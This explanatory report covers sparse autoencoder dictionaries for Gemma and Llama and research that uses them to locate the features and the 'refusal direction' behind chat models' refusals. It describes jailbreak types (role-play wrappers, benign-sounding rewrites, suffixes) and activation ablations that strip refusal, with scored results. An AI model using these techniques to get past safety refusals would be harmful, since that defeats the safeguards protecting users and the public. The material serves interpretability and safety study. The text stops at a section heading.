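# Refusal and jailbreak features in the open sparse dictionaries for Gemma and Llama

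## What are Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Neuronpedia, and what happens inside a model when it refuses?

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are free, public collections of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a large language model as a sum of separate parts, called features, many of which a person can name. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope for Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. Researchers at Fudan University and two other Chinese institutes built Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up the features of both.

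Researchers use these tools to study refusal. When a user asks a chat model for help with fraud, it usually answers with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A chat model starts as a base model, which only continues text, and its developers then train it to answer users and refuse some requests. The result of that training is stored in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which ones produce the refusal.

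### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the activation, and revises the list layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the activation $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ receives two additions:

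$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

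The entries of the list rarely mean anything by themselves. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point. In this account, the model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so each concept gets a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries, and the patterns overlap. Only a few concepts are present at any one token. If this is right, every activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set.

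### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such a list from examples, with nobody telling it what to look for. It has two halves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them as

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(f) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and returns a strength for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) by its strength and adds the results to produce $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. The set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

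Training penalises both the squared distance between the copy and the original and the number of features in use. Without the second penalty, the network could spread every activation over thousands of features, and nothing would be readable. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. In Llama Scope it is about 50, out of 32,768 features in the narrower dictionaries. Gemma Scope enforces sparsity with JumpReLU, which zeroes any feature below its own learned threshold. Llama Scope keeps only the strongest features during training and converts to a threshold afterwards.

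Wider dictionaries can have more specific features. He et al. found a feature specific to Brexit in one of their wide dictionaries, while the closest match in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. But Lieberum et al. warn that a wide dictionary may use its extra room for frequent combinations of features it already had.

The copy is never exact, so *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) writes the activation as the copy plus an error term, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ (in the notation used above). The error matters in experiments on the model, as a toy example with invented numbers shows.

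Take a model whose activations have three entries, and a dictionary of five features. At some token the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (2.1,\ 2.8,\ 4.3)$. The encoder computes raw strengths of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, −1.0 and 5.0; every threshold is 1.0, so only features 1 and 5 stay on. Feature 1 has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and feature 5 the direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. With a decoder offset of zero, the copy and the error are

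$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = 2.0\,(1,0,0) + 5.0\,(0,0.6,0.8) = (2.0,\ 3.0,\ 4.0), \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = (0.1,\ -0.2,\ 0.3)$$

Suppose feature 5 is active on talk of weapons, and a researcher wants to know whether the model's refusal depends on it. She ablates it, which means setting its strength to zero, and adds the error back:

$$\mathbf{x}' = 2.0\,(1,0,0) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = (2.1,\ -0.2,\ 0.3)$$

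The model then continues from $\mathbf{x}'$, and she reads what it writes. Because she kept the error, the edit only subtracts feature 5's contribution from the true activation. If she had dropped the error, the later layers would have received $(2.0, 0, 0)$, and she could not have told whether a changed answer came from removing the feature or from losing everything the dictionary had failed to capture. Steering uses the same arithmetic, so doubling feature 5 gives $(2.1,\ 5.8,\ 8.3)$.

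### What the three releases contain

Each autoencoder covers one place in one model, so a full suite needs many of them. Lieberum and colleagues placed theirs at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2 billion and 9 billion parameters): the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. For the 27B model, they covered only the residual stream, at three layers. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The total rises to more than 2,000 autoencoders when versions at different sparsity levels are included.

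Llama Scope is smaller and more uniform than Gemma Scope. He et al. trained 256 autoencoders on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths at each of four positions in all 32 layers. Three of the positions match Gemma Scope's. The fourth uses a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace one feature's effect on the next.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. It also adds models that span several layers, because a single feature can be spread across layers.

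| Release | Language models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Source of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Base models, plus three layers of the 9B chat model |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 32,000 and 128,000 | Base model |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | 16,000 and 262,000, and up to 1 million at four depths | Base and chat versions of every model |

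The last column matters for refusal because only chat models reliably refuse, and ordinary text contains few refusals. The dictionaries in the two 2024 releases were trained almost entirely on base models processing ordinary documents. Even the few chat dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope were trained on such documents, wrapped in chat markers. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started from each base dictionary and trained it further on chat data, which combined users' prompts from two open datasets with answers generated by the Gemma models.

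Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that anyone looking for the features behind a behaviour use a residual stream dictionary from one of the four selected depths, with 262,000 features and 30 to 60 active at a time. Yeo and colleagues also used only residual stream dictionaries. They worked with the 2024 releases, so they applied dictionaries trained on the base models to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

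### What a Neuronpedia page shows

A downloaded dictionary is a table of unlabelled directions, and Neuronpedia gives each one a web page. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page gives a short description of the feature, the passages of text that activate it most, and the tokens that it makes more or less likely as the model's next word (the positive and negative logits). A visitor can also type in a sentence and see where the feature activates. The passages are evidence of what activates the feature and the logits are evidence of how it affects the output, but the two may not match.

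Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma 3 feature labels it "documentation links and related topics". The feature's top positive logits include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and it is active on 0.006% of tokens. Sparsity is meant to make features activate this rarely. Neuronpedia's search covers, by its own count, more than 50 million features and other directions. Visitors can search by the meaning of the labels, or run their own text through a model and see which features respond.

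Language models write nearly all the labels. In the older method, based on 2023 work at OpenAI, a GPT model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. This goes wrong when a feature's role is to predict the next token. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature labelled "citation numbers". In every sampled text, the token right after the feature's peak was the digit 8, so "say 8" was a better label. Lin's newer method also gives the labelling model the top positive logits and the tokens that follow each peak. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, it uses 24 tokens of text around each peak and ten logits. Lin concedes that the method may miss subtler patterns that span longer passages.

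To score a label, McDougall and colleagues give a model the label and a shuffled set of passages, then ask which passages activate the feature. A good label lets the model identify them. To assess the features themselves, He and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the consistency of each feature's 20 strongest passages from 1 to 5. About 10% of the features had no discernible meaning, and a check by hand gave a similar result.

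EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that language models' explanations of features resemble the ones people write, which is some reason to trust the labels. But a label usually summarises only the strongest activations, and the labelling procedure doesn't check what the feature does to the model's behaviour. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) describe a Gemma feature labelled as concerning protests and law enforcement. When they read the passages themselves, they found it was most active after words related to death. Yeo and colleagues sensibly establish a feature's effect by intervention before reading its label.

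### The refusal direction

The best-known account of refusal predates both 2024 collections and uses no autoencoder at all. Arditi and colleagues gave 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, a set of 128 harmful instructions and another of 128 harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens of the chat template that follow the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun its reply. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

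$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(\mathbf{t})$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ is one instruction. This difference in means gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. For the refusal direction, the team chose the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

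Removing the activations' component along this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the direction contributes to refusal, because a direction that merely accompanied refusal, as a rise in some "danger" signal might, would not be expected to pass both.

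In the toy model, let the refusal direction be the third axis, $(0, 0, 1)$. Ablating feature 5 reduces the activation's component along this direction from 4.3 to 0.3, so feature 5 would be a good candidate for a refusal feature. The direction gives a single number for how strongly the model tends to refuse, and the features can be used to split that number into named parts.

Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say the direction's meaning remains unclear, since it may stand for "harm" or "danger" as much as for refusal. They tested earlier Gemma and Llama models than the ones the open dictionaries cover, but Yeo and colleagues later repeated the calculation for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other research has since challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two follow-ups from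 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model could still register a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or for an unclear request, and found distinct directions for them. The original experiment still shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, but these newer results count against reading that direction as the whole mechanism.

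Lee and colleagues turn the result into a picture of refusal in three stages.

1. Decide: in the early and middle layers, the model works out from the prompt whether the request is one to refuse.
2. Write the signal: in the middle layers, the outcome enters the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across token positions.
3. Produce the text: later layers read the signal, and if it is strong enough the model writes an apology and an explanation.

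The refusal direction belongs to the second stage. Lee and colleagues describe the first and third stages as poorly understood, and feature dictionaries could help explain mainly the first. This account of the stages is rough because it is inferred from where interventions work, and nobody has traced the whole path from prompt to refusal in a Gemma or Llama model.

### Kinds of jailbreak

A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that gets the model to comply. Types of jailbreak differ in how they change the request's wording.

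A wrapper surrounds an unchanged request with other text, such as a role for the model to play or a story in which the usual rules do not apply. Arditi and colleagues classify such prompts as social engineering and mention a hypothesis that they work by changing the persona the model adopts.

Rewriting changes the wording of a harmful request so that it no longer looks harmful. WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset from 2024, has many examples. One prompt in it asks for a way to create multiple TikTok profiles and extract videos "for data analysis purposes". Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o restate it plainly as a request for a tool for unauthorised data collection. The model that had complied with the original prompt refused the plain version.

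A suffix is a string added to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. The first well-known suffixes were produced by an automatic search called GCG and read as gibberish. Yeo and colleagues found that GCG did not work on either of their models, so they used a collection of readable suffixes with words such as "fictional" or "satirical", which are close to short wrappers. Arditi and colleagues analysed only one suffix, for a small Chinese model called Qwen 1.8B, so the two papers' findings about "suffixes" concern rather different things.

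Many papers also call it jailbreaking when a researcher edits the activations directly. This requires access to the model's weights, while prompt-based jailbreaks require only a text box.

### How researchers score refusal and compliance

Experiments on refusal need a set of requests and a rule for judging the model's replies. Most of the requests come from shared benchmarks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful instructions, AdvBench and HarmBench supply more, and CatQA sorts harmful questions into 11 categories. Researchers use Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, as a harmless comparison to check whether a model has started to refuse everything.

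The simplest way to judge whether a model has refused is to look for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute and works well enough for spotting the standard refusals that a model has memorised. But a reply without such a phrase is not necessarily harmful compliance, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content.

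Yeo and colleagues show that a reply without an apology isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak. They steered Llama's features too strongly and collected the replies. One reply just repeated the word "the". Another answered a question about starting an illegal brothel with bland advice on founding a small business. A third, asked for places that buy stolen cars, listed used-car auctions that all had the same street address. Phrase matching counts all three as successful jailbreaks because none contains an apology. Llama Guard made the same mistake according to the paper's appendix and printed examples, although the main text says it gave incoherent replies low risk scores. The classifier that comes with HarmBench judged the replies correctly. Its instructions tell it to rule out irrelevant and harmless replies, so it checks whether the model did the harmful thing requested.

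Ablation and steering can damage a model, and a damaged model produces fewer apologies. A fall in the phrase-matching score is therefore weak evidence that a feature carries refusal unless another test shows that the model still works. Yeo and colleagues checked this with school mathematics problems, among other tests. Gemma normally solved 62.2% of the problems. It solved 60.1% when they intervened on the features their method selected, and 23.2% when they intervened on features chosen only because they were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

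## How do researchers find the features behind refusal?

Even at the narrower width, Llama Scope's residual stream dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B contain about a million features. The direct way to find the few behind refusal is to change features and read what the model writes to see whether it refuses, but this takes far too long to do for every feature. Researchers therefore rank features by indirect evidence: their labels, how much more active they are on harmful prompts, how closely their directions match the refusal direction, or their estimated effect on the first word of the reply.

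### Searching the labels

The quickest method is to search the feature labels for the word "refusal". Neuronpedia has a feature from layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the first layer, that GPT-4o mini labelled "instances of the word 'refusal' and its variations in context". The label may well be right, but a request for help with fraud rarely contains the word "refusal", so the feature is unlikely to activate on one. The tokens this feature promotes most are "Miguel", "ice" and "straw". Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens for a layer 2 feature labelled "instances of rejection or refusal" starts with a German library term and a fragment of programming code, and "denial" is eighth.

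A feature from layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B looks more promising. Its label on Neuronpedia is "phrases related to refusal or non-compliance", and it makes the model more likely to output "refusing", "reluctantly" and "refused". But it could be a feature for describing any refusal, such as a minister refusing to resign. It is active on 0.46% of tokens in ordinary text, very little of which is a chatbot declining a request. The Neuronpedia page has no experiment that would show whether the feature is involved in the model's own refusals.

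In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately on detecting words and on affecting the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most. The input score is the share of tokens at the feature's activation peaks that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly increased the feature's activation while the model read the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became.

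Researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the reverse was true. Few features scored high on both. Moderately raising a layer 8 feature that detects the word "primary" did nothing useful, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". Raising a layer 22 feature for hair, which had a high output score, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

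This explains why word detectors steer badly, but researchers probably couldn't use the two scores to find refusal features. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, and Yeo and colleagues found that the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B have the largest share of features that affect refusal.

Searching for refusal by label also misses features that matter. Among the Llama features that Yeo and colleagues tied to refusal by intervening on them, one is labeled "references to advertising and promotional content" and another "phrases related to safety and expertise in produce use". The passages that activate this group of features fit refusal better than the labels do. One contains the words "proceed with extreme caution", and another is about illegal imports of counterfeit goods.

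Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found the same problem on a larger scale when they ran a greedy search on the same two models. Most of the features the search returned had labels about programming and punctuation. They also asked three annotators to assign Llama features to categories of harm, using the labels and the passages that activated each feature most strongly. In only 13.42% of cases, the majority answer matched the categories of the prompts that activated the feature. The labels may be better than that figure suggests, because any activation above zero counted, and a feature can activate weakly on prompts that are barely related to it.

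### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

A search can ignore labels altogether, run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract. If $a_j(\mathbf{t})$ is the strength of feature $j$ on prompt $\mathbf{t}$, its score is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmful}}} a_j(\mathbf{t}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{t}\in D_{\text{harmless}}} a_j(\mathbf{t})$$

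Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used this score on a small Qwen chat model in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. In a dictionary trained on web text, the top-scoring feature was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second-highest was often active on line breaks, frequently in text about chemistry. The subtraction picks up every difference between harmful prompts and everyday instructions, not just harm. Harmful prompts probably mention chemicals more often, for example.

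In their version, Yeo and colleagues took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt and kept the 20 features with the largest differences. Many of these features were irrelevant to refusal, and intervening on them badly damaged Gemma, as shown earlier by its collapse on school mathematics. Prakash and colleagues tried a cruder rule, adapted from work on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They selected every feature that was active on at least a set number of tokens in the harmful prompt. Ablating those features made Gemma comply with at most 10% of prompts and Llama with at most 7%.

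Other researchers have had more success by looking only at the end of the prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) read the features at the token just before the reply. They counted how often each feature was active on harmful prompts the model refused, and subtracted how often it was active on harmless prompts the model answered. For each of their 11 kinds of refusal, they averaged the directions of the ten features with the largest differences and added the result to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

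The test set was 200 prompts on which the unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Steering with the chosen features raised refusal of the harmful requests to between 71% and 100%, depending on the kind of refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. The chosen features therefore do push the model to refuse, but they did little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because refusal of the harmless requests also rose, to between 65% and 100%. On Llama, the features chosen from prompts about crime made the model refuse 98% of the harmless requests and only 59% of the harmful ones.

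Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, got the method to work on Gemma 2 2B, where it had failed for Yeo and colleagues. They too measured the difference at the last token before the reply. They combined the 64 highest-scoring features into one direction and removed it from the activations. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing the refusal direction itself lowered the share just as far.

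The choice of token is a likely reason for the better result, since Yeo et al. found that refusal features are strongest on the chat-template tokens at the end of the prompt. But Galichin et al. also trained their own dictionary, used three times as many features and intervened differently, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement.

### Similarity to the refusal direction

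A third approach needs no feature activations at all. It compares each feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_j$ with the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random directions in Llama's 4,096-number activations, its magnitude is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The features that Yeo and colleagues finally labeled as refusal features averaged 0.23, which is far above chance but well below 1.

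A feature can resemble the refusal direction because it relates to how refusals sound. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a different small model, where the refusal direction split into a set of features for tone, including an apology, polite phrasing and an official-sounding style. Only one of these features produced the opening token that carried the causal effect, the "As" of a stock opening. That feature ranked only fourth by how much more active each feature was on refusals than on wrong answers.

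Yeo and colleagues tested similarity on its own by taking the 20 features most similar to the refusal direction across all layers. These features controlled refusal on Llama but not on Gemma. According to the paper, the failure on Gemma is probably due to a bias towards one layer. The refusal direction comes from a single layer, so the features that resemble it most are likely to be in or near that layer. They fill the 20 places, leaving out features elsewhere that also contribute to refusal.

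Another possible explanation is that some of the 20 features were inactive, since cosine similarity takes no account of the prompt. The experiment multiplied each feature's strength by a constant, which has no effect on a feature whose strength is zero. But Yeo et al. also set the features to a fixed strength, whether or not they were active, to see if the model would start refusing harmless requests. The features chosen by similarity did poorly on Gemma in that test too, so inactive features cannot be the whole explanation.

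### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates what would happen to the output if a feature changed. It is a shortcut for a slower experiment called activation patching, which needs a pair of prompts. Yeo and colleagues give the example of a request for the steps to build a bomb and the same request about a cake. The reply to the first begins with "I", as in "I am sorry", and the reply to the second with "Here", as in "Here are the steps". The quantity to watch is

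$$m = P(\text{"Here"}) - P(\text{"I"})$$

The researcher runs the model on the bomb prompt, replaces one feature's strength with its value from the cake prompt, and records the change in $m$. A large rise means that the feature was making the model more likely to output "I".

Doing this for a million features would take a million runs. Attribution patching uses the gradient of $m$ instead, which gives an estimate for every feature at once:

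$$\mathrm{IE}_j \approx \overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}}\,\bigl(f_j^{\text{cake}} - f_j^{\text{bomb}}\bigr)$$

IE stands for indirect effect, and the bar means an average over several points between the two sets of activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to dictionary features, and Yeo and colleagues followed it in averaging over ten points. In an invented example, a feature has a strength of 5 on the bomb prompt and 1 on the cake prompt, and the average gradient is −0.1. The estimate is then $-0.1 \times (1-5) = 0.4$, a large shift towards "Here".

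The two prompts need to be about the same length, which is hard to arrange with ordinary requests. Yeo and colleagues avoided this problem by running the harmful prompt a second time with the refusal direction removed and using those activations instead of the harmless prompt's.

The method's weakness is that $m$ covers only the first word of the reply, while a refusal takes a sentence or more. Many things besides refusal affect whether a reply begins with "I", such as whether the model is about to tell a story in the first person. On Gemma, the top features often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax", and intervening on them had little effect on refusal. Attribution and the other feature searches worked somewhat better on Llama. Yeo and colleagues think this is because Llama Scope controls the number of active features more tightly.

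*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* avoids the first-word problem by using gradients to search for features that increase activation along the refusal direction. The search therefore depends even more heavily on that direction.

### Combining similarity and attribution

Yeo and colleagues' own method uses similarity to draw up a shortlist and attribution to choose from it.

1. In every layer, take the ten features most similar to the refusal direction. This gives 260 candidates for Gemma 2 2B and 320 for Llama 3.1 8B.
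2. Run attribution patching on the candidates only, average each one's score over the tokens of the prompt, and keep the 20 highest. Each prompt gets its own 20.
3. Multiply the strengths of those 20 by a negative number while the model writes its reply, and have the HarmBench classifier judge whether the reply is harmful.

The quota of ten per layer stops one layer from taking all the places, and the shortlist keeps out features for creativity and code. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) offers some independent support for mixing criteria. In its experiments on several tasks, the features with the top statistical scores were not the best choice for steering. Features that closely resembled a direction learned by a classifier tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding such neighbours to the selection.

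The comparison used 100 prompts each from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. The combined method weakened refusal effectively on both models. In a separate check on Gemma, it had a jailbreak score of 68 out of 100 at the researchers' chosen strength. A stronger intervention raised that score to 75 but lowered the model's score on a reasoning test by two points. Steering the features in the opposite direction made both models refuse harmless requests.

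The side effects differ more between the two models than between most of the methods. In the table, loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of replies to everyday instructions, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems and ARC is a multiple-choice reasoning test. Both scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Loss, Gemma | Loss, Llama | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | ARC, Gemma | ARC, Llama |
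|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.291 | 0.145 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.337 | 0.150 | 59.8 | 84.4 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Activation difference | 1.012 | 0.251 | 23.2 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 78.9 |
| Similarity | 0.321 | 0.215 | 57.6 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| Attribution | 0.353 | 0.219 | 60.0 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Combination | 0.310 | 0.224 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

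The combination did less damage than removing the refusal direction on Gemma, by all three measures, but more on Llama, where it had the lowest ARC score of any method. The paper says that the combination had the smallest drop in accuracy everywhere except on ARC with Llama, but attribution alone had a slightly smaller drop on ARC with Gemma too. This counts only slightly in attribution's favour, since an intervention that barely affects refusal can be expected to have little effect on other abilities.

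### How much of the result is built in?

Yeo and colleagues chose the features and calculated the refusal direction on the same prompts they used for the test. They used a separate training set only to choose the number of features and the strength of the intervention. Because each prompt had 20 features picked to suit it, the scores are weak evidence that those features would control refusal on a new prompt.

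They reply that they wanted to see which method best finds a small causal set of features, in order to understand refusal, and were not testing generalisation. As evidence of generalisation, they cite a later experiment in which the features help a classifier recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the ranking, because every method had the same advantage. The classifier is weaker evidence, since a feature can help recognise a new prompt without controlling the model's answer to it. Better evidence is that the features common to seven categories of harm in CatQA overlapped by more than 60% with those the method picked for WildJailbreak prompts, which suggests that the search finds many of the same features when the prompts change.

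The shortlist raises a more serious difficulty. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a model stops refusing when its activations lose their component along the refusal direction. Multiplying the strength $f_j$ of a feature by $c$ changes that component by

$$(c-1)\,f_j\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{r})$$

if $\mathbf{v}_j$ has length 1. Every candidate is on the shortlist because its cosine is high. When $c$ is zero or negative, each active candidate with a positive cosine therefore lowers the component. Twenty features with a strength of 5 and a cosine of 0.2 would lower it by $20 \times 5 \times 0.2 = 20$ when ablated. Some control over refusal is thus guaranteed before anyone knows what the features are. The direction also enters a second time, through the run that stands in for the harmless prompt in attribution patching.

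Yeo and colleagues concede that the shortlist may be a poor one and that it depends on the quality of the refusal direction, but their concern is that it might miss features. They treat the effect of removing the direction as an upper limit that any set of features can only approximate. If the goal is to approximate that effect, it makes sense to choose features close to the direction, but the experiment then shows which features make up the direction and adds little independent evidence that refusal works through them. However, closeness to the direction does not guarantee much control over refusal. In the same comparison, the features chosen by similarity alone were the closest to the direction, and they failed on Gemma.

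Choosing features by activation difference looks like a way out, but it only goes part of the way. Since an activation is the sum of its features plus an offset and an error, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations at a given token is

$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_j d_j\,\mathbf{v}_j + \Delta\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the difference between the average errors. The features with the largest $d_j$ are the largest terms in the refusal direction. This makes one of Joad and colleagues' results less surprising than it looks. They rebuilt each refusal direction from features chosen by how often they were active, and got cosine similarities of mostly 0.85 to 0.97. Galichin and colleagues reached only 0.51 with 64 features, yet removing their version weakened refusal as much as removing the original. They had also fitted the features' weights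 to the refusal direction, so their test isn't independent of it either.

A fair check would be to choose the features on one set of prompts, then test those same features on prompts about other kinds of harm. Researchers could do this with the three benchmarks by choosing features on AdvBench and testing them on the other two, with any duplicates removed. The features may work less well on the new prompts, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2 features for recognising answerable questions transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

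The check would also need a stricter control than those in use. Prakash and colleagues replaced their selected features with equal numbers of random active ones, and got no jailbreaks on Llama and five on Gemma, out of 861 harmful prompts. This rules out that ablating any active features would work. But most random features are far from the refusal direction, so a better control would use features that are as active and as close to it as the selected ones, but have low attribution scores. If ablating these weakened refusal equally well, attribution would add nothing. Joad et al. come closest to a fair check so far, with their test set and random controls, though their feature experiments mainly pushed models towards refusal.

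Researchers should then repeat the search on a second dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. If a refusal feature appears in one dictionary but not the other, it may reflect how the dictionary was trained more than how the model refuses.

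## What in a request sets off refusal?

The features nearest the refusal direction reflect a decision that the model has more or less made. To find out what leads to that decision, researchers have to look at earlier layers, where the model is still processing what the request is about. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the refusal signal backwards in Gemma 2 2B and found mostly features about harm. Yeo and colleagues then asked whether harm features and refusal features are separate, and whether the harm features drive the refusal features.

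### Tracing the signal backwards

Lee, Breck and Arditi started with a number for how strongly Gemma is about to refuse. They took the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the chat template, and measured its component along the refusal direction:

$$R = \mathbf{x}_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They then went back to layer 5 and calculated the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activation of each token in the prompt. This gradient is itself a direction, and a small push along it raises $R$ faster than an equal push any other way. To connect it to features, they took its dot product with each feature's direction in the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 5, and added up the results over the prompt:

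$$\mathrm{RG}_j = \sum_i \mathbf{v}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i^{(5)}}R$$

They call this score the relative gradient. In the earlier toy model, suppose the gradient at some token is $(0,\ 0.5,\ 1)$. Feature 5, the weapons feature, has the direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and scores $0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$, so raising it by one unit raises $R$ by about 1.1. Feature 1 has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and scores zero.

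The formula does not include the feature's strength. In attribution patching, a feature that is inactive on both prompts scores zero, but here an inactive feature can rank first. The method therefore finds concepts that would make the model refuse if they were added to the request, but it does not show which concepts caused an actual refusal. This suited the three prompts in the study, because Gemma answered all of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method would work less well on refused prompts, where $R$ may already be so high that a small push hardly changes it.

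To test the top features, they added each one's direction to the layer 5 activations, usually at the highest strength Neuronpedia lists for that feature. They added it only on the prompt tokens, not while Gemma generated its reply, to change how the model interpreted the request without directly steering the wording of the reply.

### Three borderline requests

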